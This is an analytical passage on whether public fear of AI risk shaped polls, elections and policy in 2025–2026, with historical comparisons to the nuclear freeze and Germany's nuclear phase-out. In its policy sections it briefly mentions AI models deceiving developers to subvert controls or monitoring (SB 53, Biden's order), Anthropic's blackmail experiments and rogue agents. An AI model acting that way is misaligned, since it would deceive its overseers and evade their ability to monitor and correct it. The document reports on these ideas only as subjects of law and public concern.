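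Other polls from 2025 used different wording, so they can't show whether support for a pause has changed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The gap between that figure and Politico's 48% is more likely to come from the different questions than from a fall in support during a year of alarming news.

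### The missing salience

Advocates have few people left to persuade, since 86% already favour independent safety standards. But the issue lacks salience, as Trippenbach and colleagues argued a year earlier.

The midterm elections were held on 3 November, eight weeks after Coxon's resignation. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care and AI. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that economic concerns also came first in NBC's exit polls.

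One AI issue, data centres, did reach the ballot. Large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. A data centre is built at a specific site and a local official can refuse permission, so voters know what to ask for and whom to ask.

Extinction has neither. For Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job. He is only one man, but he describes the low efficacy that makes fear appeals fail. The 39% who trust neither party on AI have a similar problem, because a voter who wants AI restrained can't tell which candidate would do it.

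### What governments had done by December

Europe had the strongest powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month.

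The Trump administration issued an executive order on 2 June that modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. These controls may slow Chinese developers, but they don't require American companies to test their models.

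Most of the rest was voluntary or proposed. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

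*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out the legislation Amodei wanted. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

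The accusation is plausible, because a slowdown also protects whoever is ahead. But Amodei's plan would constrain Anthropic too, and its rivals' support for the September call is as consistent with sincere worry as with self-interest. Legislators could test the accusation by asking which parts of the plan would burden small developers and exempting them from those parts. Sacks's reply also illustrates a political weakness of warnings from inside the industry. Opponents can dismiss them because the speakers build the technology, which is also why the warnings make headlines.

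### How much of this did fear cause?

Nobody can observe what governments would have done without public fear, so its effect on policy cannot be measured directly. The order of events does rule out some claims. The American executive order came three months before Coxon resigned, so the resignation could not have prompted it. The Commission's new powers came from a law that it proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that set its own timetable for enforcement. The chip rule is about competition with China.

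The hacking incidents that summer, which both companies had disclosed, are an obvious cause of the planned European investigations. Regulators would probably have investigated them even if the public had not been frightened. The incidents may also explain much of the fear. The Associated Press connected Coxon's warning to them, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. If a real event both alarms the public and prompts officials to act, public fear and government action will increase together even if neither affects the other.

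There is stronger evidence that fear influenced what politicians said. Sanders announced his bill the day after Coxon's posts and cited admissions by people in the industry. He was already calling for AI safeguards, so the episode may have affected his timing more than his position. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing when Politico published its poll. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. A month later, that demand had led to announcements but no federal safety law.

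### Did lawmakers argue that AI deceives?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text accused AI of lying, but the first asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

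That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The letters may have helped bring this about, though ChatGPT had also forced politicians to pay attention to AI. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of such models listed several dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", so the idea of deceptive AI did reach American policy.

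A film may have played a small part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it gave him more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and implied that he was already concerned. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which he could not have done alone if Congress had passed its provisions into law.

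California provides a better test because one state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on the same subject and only one became law. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and similar harm by a model acting with little human oversight. The argument for the bill rested on what such models might be able to do, and deception was not one of the harms the bill defined. When Wiener criticised the veto, he spoke of the need for "oversight of massive corporations".

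Newsom's veto shows that a politician can accept a warning about AI and still reject a law meant to address it. He wrote in his veto message that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It was backed by a report from an expert group he had convened, and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 53 required less than the first bill and had more support from experts and industry. Those differences explain its success at least as well as any increase in public fear.

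One of the four kinds of incident that companies must report under SB 53 is a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The law leaves out behaviour in tests designed to produce it, which would exclude Anthropic's blackmail experiments, and it counts deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other three kinds all involve actual harm, so deception is the only one that a company must report before anybody gets hurt.

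This is the clearest case of the idea that AI deceives entering law. The legislators meant deception in the narrow, functional sense, because they needed to describe a failure that a company could recognise and report, which words such as "evil" or "unhinged" would not have done.

### *The Day After* and the nuclear freeze

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby town slowly die. The evidence that the film changed opinion is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues imply. *Before and After The Day After* (1986), by William Adams and colleagues, compared national telephone polls from before and after the broadcast and found little change in views on nuclear policy. Other researchers found clearer effects on how much viewers thought about nuclear war and how terrible they expected it to be.

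Such polls might show little effect from a powerful film for several reasons. Publicity had been building for weeks, so some people may have changed their minds before pollsters first interviewed them. After the film, ABC aired an interview in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's policy, and then a panel discussion. Most Americans also already believed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

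The nuclear freeze campaign, which called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, had its greatest successes before the film. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters approved a freeze that year in most of the states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983. The Senate rejected one that October, three weeks before the film was broadcast, and new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany three days after the broadcast.

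Polls regularly found that around 70% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze. Yet in 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Most supporters of the freeze evidently cared more about other issues. That result is a reason for advocates of AI regulation to take less comfort from an 86% approval rating.

Reagan may have been the film's most important viewer. He saw it at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, including the ones in West Germany. Some historians, notably Lawrence Wittner, give the peace movement much of the credit for Reagan's change of direction. Others emphasise Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, the Soviet Union's economic troubles or Reagan's long-standing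 dislike of nuclear weapons. With so many other influences in the four years between the film and the treaty, it is hard to tell how much the film mattered.

Reagan went on to write in his diary entry that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. A campaigner for the freeze would have agreed with the second aim but not the first. Fear did not change either one's policy, because each already had a remedy in mind. Similarly, a president who becomes convinced that superintelligence is terrifyingly powerful may decide to slow down or to build it before China does.

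### When frightened governments choose badly

Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power shows what can go wrong when public fear changes policy. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days, Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to close temporarily, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all the country's reactors by 2022.

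Public alarm had grown while the German plants had not changed, and an important state election, which the Greens went on to win, was two weeks away. It is therefore easier to attribute the policy change to public fear here than it is with AI. But the fear revived an old plan, since an earlier German government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate how the grid would have run with the reactors still open. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. They estimated that the phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Even the largest estimates of what Germany gained by avoiding accidents and nuclear waste were far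 smaller.

Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices then rose and people heated their homes less. They estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

Supporters of the closures can reply that the benefit of avoiding a very rare disaster is hard to measure, and that a country may reasonably refuse to accept the risk. Both estimates also depend on a model of what would have happened without the closures. But they illustrate how easily frightened people compare a danger with safety when the real alternative is another danger, in this case coal, which kills people a few at a time and rarely makes the news.

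Whether a frightened public would make the same mistake with AI depends on the policy. If the United States alone stopped developing powerful models, companies elsewhere might continue with less care, which is a version of Trump's objection about China. Requiring independent tests for every model sold in the country would carry less of that risk, because foreign developers would have to pass them too. The tests would still take time and money, and might delay useful products. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower development when they supported safety standards, but Quinnipiac didn't ask them what they thought would take its place.
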